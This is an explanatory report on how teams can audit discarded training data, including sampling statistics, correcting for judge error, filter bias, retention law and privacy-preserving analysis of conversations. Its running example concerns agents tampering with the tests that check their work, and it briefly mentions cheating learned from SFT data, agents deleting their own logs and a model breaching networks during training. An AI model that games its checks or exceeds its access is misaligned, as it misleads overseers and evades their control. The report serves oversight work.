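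A team can avoid most of this confusion by calculating every score for every record before it deletes anything. *RedPajama* (2024) describes the largest example, the second version of its web dataset, which contains 113 billion documents in five languages. Each document is labeled with quality measurements taken from the rules of C4, Gopher and other pipelines. The dataset includes 80.5 billion documents that a simple language model rated least like Wikipedia, a group that the first version discarded. Anyone can apply C4's rules to the labels and see what those rules would remove.

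Other projects publish the data from before a filter ran. Dodge and others audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), and they host one version of the corpus with no cleaning and another cleaned without the "bad words" list. Any text in the second version that is missing from the finished corpus was removed by the list. *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset in more than a thousand languages, also comes with an unfiltered version, and Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* repository has had a separate folder of removed documents for at least one small language.

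The FineWeb2 team also stored the number of copies found for each page that survived deduplication. In most of the languages the team checked, the filters removed a larger share of the pages with no copies or very many copies than of those with a moderate number. The team used these removal rates to decide how often each page should appear in training, from once to ten times, and the resulting models improved.

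A team can label documents for more than quality. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) object that a single quality score mixes several properties and doesn't show why a document scored low. They released more than three billion document annotations covering 18 properties, including safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) keeps unsafe text in the training data and inserts a special warning marker at random points in it. This changes what the model learns, so a team using this method still needs to store the original text.

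Not every open project keeps its raw data. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, includes a standard questionnaire with an item on whether the raw data was saved for unanticipated uses. The response is "The original raw data was not kept." The filtering software is public, so outsiders can rerun it on any source they can still obtain, but not on pages that have since disappeared.

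All these examples concern text from the web. For a discarded rollout, a log entry might contain:

- the model version, the task and the date
- the rule that removed the rollout, with its version, score and cut-off
- every other rule that the rollout broke
- the number of similar rollouts removed with it
- the location of the original, or a note that it no longer exists

A million entries of 500 bytes each take up 500 megabytes, which is trivial for a company that trains models. The originals take up far more space, and privacy law may limit how long a team can keep them.

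The log should store each record's score, because a team may not be able to reproduce it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a judge model whose agreement with human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, could change by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a score near a cut-off changes between runs, a second run may not explain why the pipeline removed a record.

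### How many discards to read

Suppose a team discards a million agent logs while preparing SFT data, and wants to know how many of them show an agent tampering with the tests that check its work. It draws 300 at random, reads them and finds no tampering. If r is the true share of tampering, the chance that n random logs contain no case is

(1 − r)^n.

If a team checks n randomly chosen discarded logs and finds none of the kind it is looking for, it can be 95 per cent confident that such logs make up less than about 3/n of everything discarded. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 300 logs, the limit is about 1 per cent, so a million discarded logs could still include up to about 10,000 of them.

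Finding rare behaviour requires reading many more logs. If an agent tampers in one log in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in n logs is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 95 per cent at about 30,000 logs. At a minute per log, reading 300 logs takes five hours and reading 30,000 takes 500 hours. A log with hundreds of steps would probably take longer than a minute.

The team can use its time better by dividing the discards into groups and reading more from the group where it expects problems. Say a cheap keyword search marks 10,000 of the million logs as suspicious and leaves 990,000 as ordinary. The team reads 1,000 from each group and finds 50 cases of tampering among the suspicious logs and 2 among the ordinary ones. To estimate the total, it has to scale each result up to the size of its group:

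| Group | Logs | Read | Found | Rate in sample | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,980 |
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 52 | | 2,480 |

The estimate is 2,480 cases, or about 0.25 per cent. If the team pooled its samples, it would get 52 out of 2,000, or 2.6 per cent. That is about ten times too high, because half of the logs it read came from a group that makes up only 1 per cent of the discards.

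Most of the estimated cases are in the ordinary group, although the team found only two in the 1,000 logs it read there. That part of the estimate is also the least certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent, or roughly 240 to 7,100 logs. If the team has time to read more, it should read ordinary logs.

Reading suspicious logs is still worthwhile because it gives the team more cases of tampering to study. A simple random sample of 2,000 logs from the whole million would contain about 20 suspicious ones, and the team could expect to find about five cases of tampering in total instead of 52. Five may be too few for the team to see what the cases have in common.

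### Reading the sample

People who read samples for an audit need a clear question. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers during use. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from a web crawl and said whether they would remove each one. They could also note what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it. Asking readers "Is this good training data?" instead would lead them to repeat the filter's work.

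The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. A toxicity classifier had flagged one sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. A student objected that people with the condition would lose health information if the sentence were removed.

The 88.5 per cent figure applies to the sample and may not apply to the whole crawl. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, where mistakes are probably most common. To estimate how often the filters are wrong overall, they would have to weight each group by its size, as in the agent-log example.

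The students gave the same answer for 85 per cent of the sentences, which sounds high. But both wanted to keep most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72 per cent:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46.

A single reader's verdict is therefore weak evidence about a borderline record. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used a stricter procedure to review conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. One reviewer looked for problems in each type of conversation, and a second then tried to refute every finding. Of the 147 suspected problems, 85 survived the second review.

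Reviewers of discarded agent logs could judge whether each log contains evidence about the model that the kept logs lack, and what the team would do about it. They need to know the task, the available tools and the rule that removed the log. Without the task description, for example, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent had permission to edit a test.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When the sample is too large for people to review, a team can have a language model judge the records. The share that the judge flags usually differs from the true rate, because the judge misses some real cases and flags some harmless records. The size of the error depends on the judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, which is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity*, q₀, which is the share of harmless records that it does not flag.

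*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation of the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true rate, the judge flags a share q₁ of the real cases and a share 1 − q₀ of the rest. The total share it flags is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 2 per cent of the discards, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The estimated true rate is then

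(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 per cent. In 100,000 discards, that is about 1,270 real cases. The judge finds roughly 1,010 of them and adds about 990 false alarms, so almost half of the records it flags are harmless.

This estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were really 98 per cent, false alarms alone would account for every flag and the estimate would fall to zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. If the team had tested the judge on 100 known cases and 1,000 known harmless records before running it on the 100,000 discards, the formula would give an interval of about 0.3 to 2.0 per cent. With 10,000 harmless records, the interval would narrow to about 1.0 to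 1.6 per cent.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten records of each kind, and then using the judge's early error rates to decide which kind to label more of. In this example, labelling more harmless records helps most, although a team might want to collect more examples of misbehaviour.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is only slightly above 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new records as on the ones used to measure it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, measured its judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews, then applied the same rates to pairs of human reviews as well. It calls this assumption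 plausible but untested.

This assumption is riskier for discards. A judge tested on tidy, finished logs may do much worse on logs that break off or end in repetition, which are the kind a cleaning step discards. The team should measure the judge's accuracy on a labelled sample of discards.

### From a finding to a cause

A discard log helps a team work out why a problem occurred. Among the million agent logs in the example, it might show that 41 of the 50 suspicious cases came from one set of coding exercises, and that a repetition rule removed nearly all of them because the agents kept printing the same error. The team could then look for the same exercises among the kept logs and check whether tampering earned a reward. If it did, the team would repair the exercises. The team might also send logs from that set to a monitor before the repetition rule runs. If it left the rule alone, it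 would record why, so that whoever finds the next case doesn't have to start again.

A team that reads individual records can miss a shift in the whole dataset. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains a method the company developed to measure such shifts for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. The company had filtered sexual and violent images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the filters to catch nearly all harmful images, so they removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, most of which didn't break its rules.

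The filters also changed what the remaining images showed. When OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering, "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" only 6 per cent. To test the effect on a model, it trained one version of an earlier image generator on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests two causes: the original data may have shown women more often in sexualised contexts, and the filters may have been biased.

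Counting words works only for words that somebody thinks to check. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each. It then gave each image x in the filtered dataset the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image counts four times as much in training. In OpenAI's simplified example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The filtered dataset is then two-thirds cats. An ideal classifier would give dogs a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and cats a weight of about 0.43/0.57 = 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

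OpenAI kept the classifier simple because it wanted to detect broad categories that the filter had made less common, and a powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 per cent of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts that OpenAI had found.

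The same method might work for agent logs, though this is a proposal. A team could train a classifier to distinguish the logs before cleaning from the logs after it, then read the surviving logs with the highest weights. If most of them came from long tasks in which the agent got stuck, the team would know that its cleaning had disproportionately removed logs of such tasks. But reweighting can only increase the influence of records that survived, so it couldn't help if the filter had removed every log of an agent tampering with a test.

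According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI also made its filters less selective for the next version, which enlarged the training dataset and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Does the filter matter to the model?

Removal counts measure how much a filter takes out, but not how the removal affects the model. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules separately, the rule that deletes lines without final punctuation removed about 30 per cent of the tokens and helped the test model more than any other single rule. But the remaining rules together removed only about 7 per cent and helped even more.

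A large count of discarded items can also cause needless alarm. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's training images for DALL·E 2, including pictures of the same clock at different times of day, which might have helped the model learn to tell the time. OpenAI worried that deduplication had harmed the model, so it trained one model on the full dataset and another on the deduplicated version. Human judges slightly preferred images from the model trained on deduplicated data.

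The most direct test is to train small models with and without the filter. For a fair comparison, both models should have the same design and train on the same number of tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained its filtered and unfiltered versions on equal numbers of text segments in the same order, and only the contents differed.

The team also has to decide what replaces the removed text. Tice and colleagues used random documents that had passed their filter, which keeps the amount of text constant but can change the mix of subjects. O'Brien and colleagues, in the milder version of their filter, instead used documents that contained blocklisted terms but that a classifier had judged acceptable. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a drop in the model's knowledge of dangerous biology might have come from training on less science overall.

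One training run per dataset version may not be enough, because two models trained on the same kind of data can differ by chance. Penedo and colleagues trained two models for each version of their dataset, using different random samples and starting weights, and compared the averages. Their project took more than 70 models and about 80,000 hours on high-end processors. For FineWeb2, the researchers trained 207 small models in nine languages to compare ways of setting filter thresholds, with unfiltered text as one baseline.

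The result also depends on what the team measures. *RedPajama* compares models of 468 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. The table gives three of its results (lower perplexity is better).

| Training text | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 36.4 | 19.7 |
| Near-copies removed, Gopher rules applied | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| Near-copies removed, C4 rules applied | 36.8 | 36.3 |

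Both filtered versions scored slightly higher on the benchmarks but were worse at predicting the Pile's varied text, and the version filtered with the C4 rules was much worse. A team that looked only at benchmark scores would conclude that the filters did no harm. The team would need a separate test for oversight, such as detecting deception in agent logs.

Small models are only a guide to large ones, because a filter that helps a small model may eventually hold back a larger one, as the results of Mohri and colleagues suggest. A paired run also can't show whether the discarded data contains evidence, since a filter might have no measurable effect on a model and still remove the only logs that show how the model learned to cheat.

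### How an audit can fail

A judge can make the same mistakes as the filter it checks. Stranisci and colleagues found that two of their three guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed fairly closely with a simple blocklist of sexual words (kappa about 0.5 for each) but only weakly with the other three filters. Either guardrail, if used to check what the blocklist had removed, would often react to the same words and confirm the blocklist's mistakes. The two guardrails also agreed with each other (kappa 0.60), so using both would help less than it seems. A human reader, or a judge that works differently, provides a more independent check.

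Reviewers may also see only records with high scores. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a classifier that rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored samples of the documents rated 3 or higher. It confirmed only 2.7 per cent of the 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, and rated 61 per cent benign. Typical false alarms included spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

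This check revealed a great many false alarms, but as the paper points out, it could not measure how many harmful documents were among the roughly 95 per cent of the corpus that scored below 3. If one in 1,000 of those documents were severe, they would outnumber the severe documents above the cut-off by about five to two.

OpenAI looked for such misses when it built the filters for DALL·E 2. It trained hundreds of versions of its classifier on different parts of the labelled data to find harmful images that the classifier tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label them. This method finds more misses of known kinds. A team still needs a random sample from below the cut-off to estimate the total number of misses or to find new kinds.

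Finally, a judge can flag a problem without anybody acting on it. In 220 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, the built-in judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the customer's basket or in the step that asks for confirmation before an order. The judge could score only three qualities, none of which fitted, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use these scores. It checked only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions, and reported no failures.

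Human review confirmed 23 defects in an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, but the software had flagged none of the conversations. By the rule of three, it probably catches fewer than 13 per cent of such defects. The correction formula can't recover the true rate from a count of zero. Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's product, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but any team could make the same mistake with a discard log. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the log, and the team has to decide in advance which entries require a response.

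No published study appears to have recovered a safety finding from data a pipeline had discarded. The closest case concerns text quality. After Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication had removed the higher-quality part of a 2013 crawl, they compared more than 50 statistics between a good and a bad version of that crawl. They derived 16 candidate rules from the comparison and used three in their final pipeline. OpenAI's goblin investigation and Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts produced safety findings from records the companies still had. Those findings are a good reason to expect useful evidence in discarded data, but nobody has measured how much there is.

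A team can test its audit by planting known cases. It might add 100 logs of agents tampering with tests to the million discards, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the judge flags 60 of them, its sensitivity to such cases is around 60 per cent. If only 20 of those 60 reach a person, the team also needs to fix how flagged logs get from the judge to the reviewers. Real cases may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the sensitivity estimate is probably too high.

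## What do privacy, security and the law allow or require teams to keep?

No developer can lawfully and safely keep everything that cleaning and filtering remove, though that would be the simplest way to give auditors material to sample. The main rules on cleaning require developers to describe their filters but not to keep what the filters removed, and privacy law often requires them to delete it.

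### The risks of keeping everything

Discards can be more dangerous to store than the data that passes the filter, because many filters are designed to pick out dangerous material. For example, the documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out for their links to biological weapons would save an attacker some of the work of finding training material. Storing what a privacy filter removes would likewise put bank statements and home addresses in one place.

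Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to such images in LAION-5B, a public index of pictures used to train image generators. LAION, the organisation behind the index, later removed links by comparing them with lists of hashes, or fingerprints, from child-protection groups, so it did not have to hold the images. But US law requires online services to report such images when they discover them and to preserve the reported material for a year, a rare case in which a company must by law keep something its filter caught.

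Copyright also limits storage. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Research organisations may keep theirs for scientific research, which includes verifying results. A university therefore has a firmer legal basis than a company for archiving the web pages it rejected.

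Storage cost matters less for text than people often assume. An agent log of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly 0.4 megabytes, so a million of them would fit on one large disk. Activations take far more space. A model with the dimensions of the largest Salamandra model, 40 layers of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, produces about 0.66 megabytes of activations per token, or 66 gigabytes for the same log. Storing the text and weights and recomputing the activations from them takes far less space.

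Archived bad examples can also end up back in training data, for example if somebody copies a folder of discarded rollouts into the wrong dataset. The Countdown-Code experiment showed that even a small number of cheats in SFT data can lead a model to cheat later. Teams can reduce this risk by giving the archive separate access rights and by adding a unique string of characters to every archived record, so that the training software can be set to reject any record containing it. Benchmark designers already use such strings to help developers keep test questions out of training data.

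### What developers must write down

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare. The list, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", and measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Providers give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to new models from 2 August 2025 and gave providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

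The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) sets out a voluntary code of practice, with a chapter on meeting these duties. Companies that sign it agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release. They could therefore keep a description of a filter for a decade even if they immediately deleted everything the filter removed.

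The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, in which providers describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with blocklists or classifiers, and how they respected copyright opt-outs. A provider can complete it without mentioning quality filters, deduplication or deleted refusals. Researchers who searched exhaustively for these summaries in January 2026 found only five.

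California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must state, among other things, whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. The stated purpose is useful because a disclosure such as "we removed failed runs to improve coding scores" would show an investigator where to look. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose how many records a filter removed or whether any of them still exist.

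| Rule | Who sees the description | What it covers about cleaning | Must the developer keep the discards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Regulators, on request | Methods of cleaning and filtering | No |
| European Commission template | The public | Removal of illegal content, copyright opt-outs | No |
| California AB 2013 | The public | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | No |

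The *Salamandra Technical Report* goes well beyond these requirements in describing how the data was filtered. The team gave each document from its curated sources a quality score between 0 and 1 and kept those above 0.8, but used a cut-off of 0.2 for its own Spanish collections of biomedical, scientific and legal text. Readers can therefore tell that a document scoring 0.5 would have been kept in one collection and discarded from another. But the team plans to keep only the final version of the dataset, which it will not distribute, and it did not keep the raw data, so nobody can now count how many useful documents scored just below the cut-off.

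Deleting the raw data did not remove the privacy problem either. The team warns that names, phone numbers and email addresses from the web may remain in the final dataset. It gives no reason for deleting the raw data, though disk space was one factor in its choice of sources. The deletion is at least on record, so later investigators will know not to look for an archive.

### What developers must delete

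The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. Its principle of *data minimisation* limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires. Under *storage limitation*, an organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest can justify longer storage, with safeguards. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim.

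The regulation sets no general number of days, so the stated purpose matters a great deal in judging how long a team may keep data. A team might write that it keeps rejected agent logs for 90 days so that two reviewers can check a random sample for tampering. A regulator could then compare the period with the task, though it might still find 90 days too long. It couldn't make that comparison if the team kept the logs because they may be useful one day.

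Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) summarises three criteria for anonymity from draft European guidelines. The data must contain no combination of details unique to one person, must be impossible to match with information held elsewhere, and must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. Few agent logs would meet these criteria, because they are full of file names, email addresses and fragments of private documents. Deleting the names is often not sufficient. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop over a conversation, notes that rare wording can be enough to identify a writer.

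### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A duty to delete can conflict with a duty to preserve evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The news organisations in the case wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work, and argued that OpenAI was losing evidence whenever it deleted a chat. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy law might require it to delete.

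OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The company stored the logs separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. The order didn't cover business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs from them to preserve.

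For European users' data, an American court order does not by itself qualify for the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, which covers only duties under EU or member-state law. A company under such an order has to rely on another exception, such as the one for legal claims, and hope that regulators accept it.

In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI could delete new chats again, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case, and it had to keep preserving chats from accounts that the news organisations had identified.

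The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. The magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

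If reviewers found no copied article in a random sample of that size, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about one conversation in seven million contained one. The sample would have supported that estimate even if OpenAI had not had to keep nearly everyone's deleted chats for months. But it would cover only chats that still existed when somebody drew it.

### Studying conversations without reading them

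Developers can also extract what they need from conversations and show analysts only the result. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, now called Anthropic Insights. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups answers with similar meanings and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

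Tamkin and colleagues tested how well their method protected privacy on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples. In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to identify users from published results. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project.

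*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attack could extract private medical details from a local copy of Clio despite its safeguards. The paper calls for formal mathematical guarantees of privacy. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

The minimum group size is the safeguard that costs oversight most. If a study samples n conversations, each from a different user, and a group needs at least m users, a behaviour can appear as a group of its own only if its share of conversations is at least

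m / n.

Willison quotes a goal of at least 1,000 users per group, which corresponds to 0.4 per cent of a sample of 250,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues mention 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, or 0.02 per cent of the same sample. A behaviour as rare as Claude Mythos Preview's successful network breaches in training (about 0.01 per cent) would produce about 25 cases in that sample, too few to meet either minimum.

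Anthropic merges some small groups into larger ones, so rare cases may remain under a vague description. Each conversation goes into only one group. If 25 agents deleted their own logs while maintaining a server, a study that sorted conversations by task would probably put them all under server maintenance. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic decided to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users of unusual tools but also hide more unusual behaviour.

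A researcher could instead ask directly whether the assistant concealed anything. But Clio's published accuracy figures come from questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved. When a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

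Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of the text. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

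Anthropic's staff also reviewed the results before sharing them, and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, mainly where a description revealed how users had evaded safeguards. Those percentages exclude groups already dropped for being below the minimum size. The staff told the researchers which groups they had removed or edited and why, which amounts to a small discard log.

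For its own safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimums and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results. Anthropic used it this way to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues don't recommend Clio for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio also leaves out organisations with zero-data-retention agreements.

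### What partial records can prove

A team has several options between archiving everything and keeping only a description. These options preserve different kinds of evidence, so it makes sense to combine them.

| What the team keeps | What it can still prove | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | That a particular text was among the discards, if somebody has a copy | What an unknown record contained |
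| Counts and scores | How much each rule removed, and when that changed | Whether the rule was right |
| Full records for a short time | Exactly what happened, if somebody looks in time | Anything about a problem found later |
| A sealed random sample | Roughly how common a behaviour was, even years later | Much about very rare behaviour |
| Group descriptions | Which uses and problems were widespread | What happened in any one conversation |

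*Hashes* work best for long texts. A hash of a phone number offers little protection, because a modern graphics card can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in seconds. Ordinary hashes also miss near-copies. MinHash signatures can match them, but they reveal more about the text.

*Counts and scores* take little storage, and teams can keep them after deleting the text. The code published with *The Prompt Is Not the Query* records the hashes of its sources, the rules and the number of records each filter removed, without revealing the private transcripts. Anthropic's retention policy has allowed the company to keep text flagged for a violation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the last five years, with the text gone, a reviewer could establish that flags had doubled but not whether the classifier had been right. The other fields of a discard log could help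 explain the increase, because a rule's version number might show that the threshold changed in the same week.

*Short retention* keeps everything an investigator could want, but only for a while. OpenAI took about four months to trace its goblins, and a 30-day archive would have lost the first affected answers well before then. Companies also tend to keep data longer when they have a commercial use for it. Constantinescu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* that Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, and the normal limit for everyone else is 30 days.

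A *sealed sample* is a random selection of discards that the team encrypts and opens only for a stated reason, such as a serious incident. Suppose a team seals 1 per cent of a million discarded logs. If 2,480 of the million show tampering, as in the earlier audit example, the sample will contain about 25 of them, enough to study. If only ten do, the chance that it contains any is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

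or less than 10 per cent. The team can add suspicious logs at a higher rate to improve those odds, as long as it records the rate. By publishing a hash of the sealed file on the day it was made, the team can later prove that nobody has swapped its contents. Encryption does not take personal data outside the GDPR, so the sample still needs a purpose and a deletion date.

*Access for outside auditors* allows an independent check of whichever of these records exist. Auditors can draw the sample, choose the questions and confirm that a published count matches the files, all on the developer's own computers. They could also be shown material that developers hide from customers, such as raw reasoning traces. Access works best if it begins before anything goes wrong, because after the retention period, an auditor can confirm only that the developer followed its deletion schedule.
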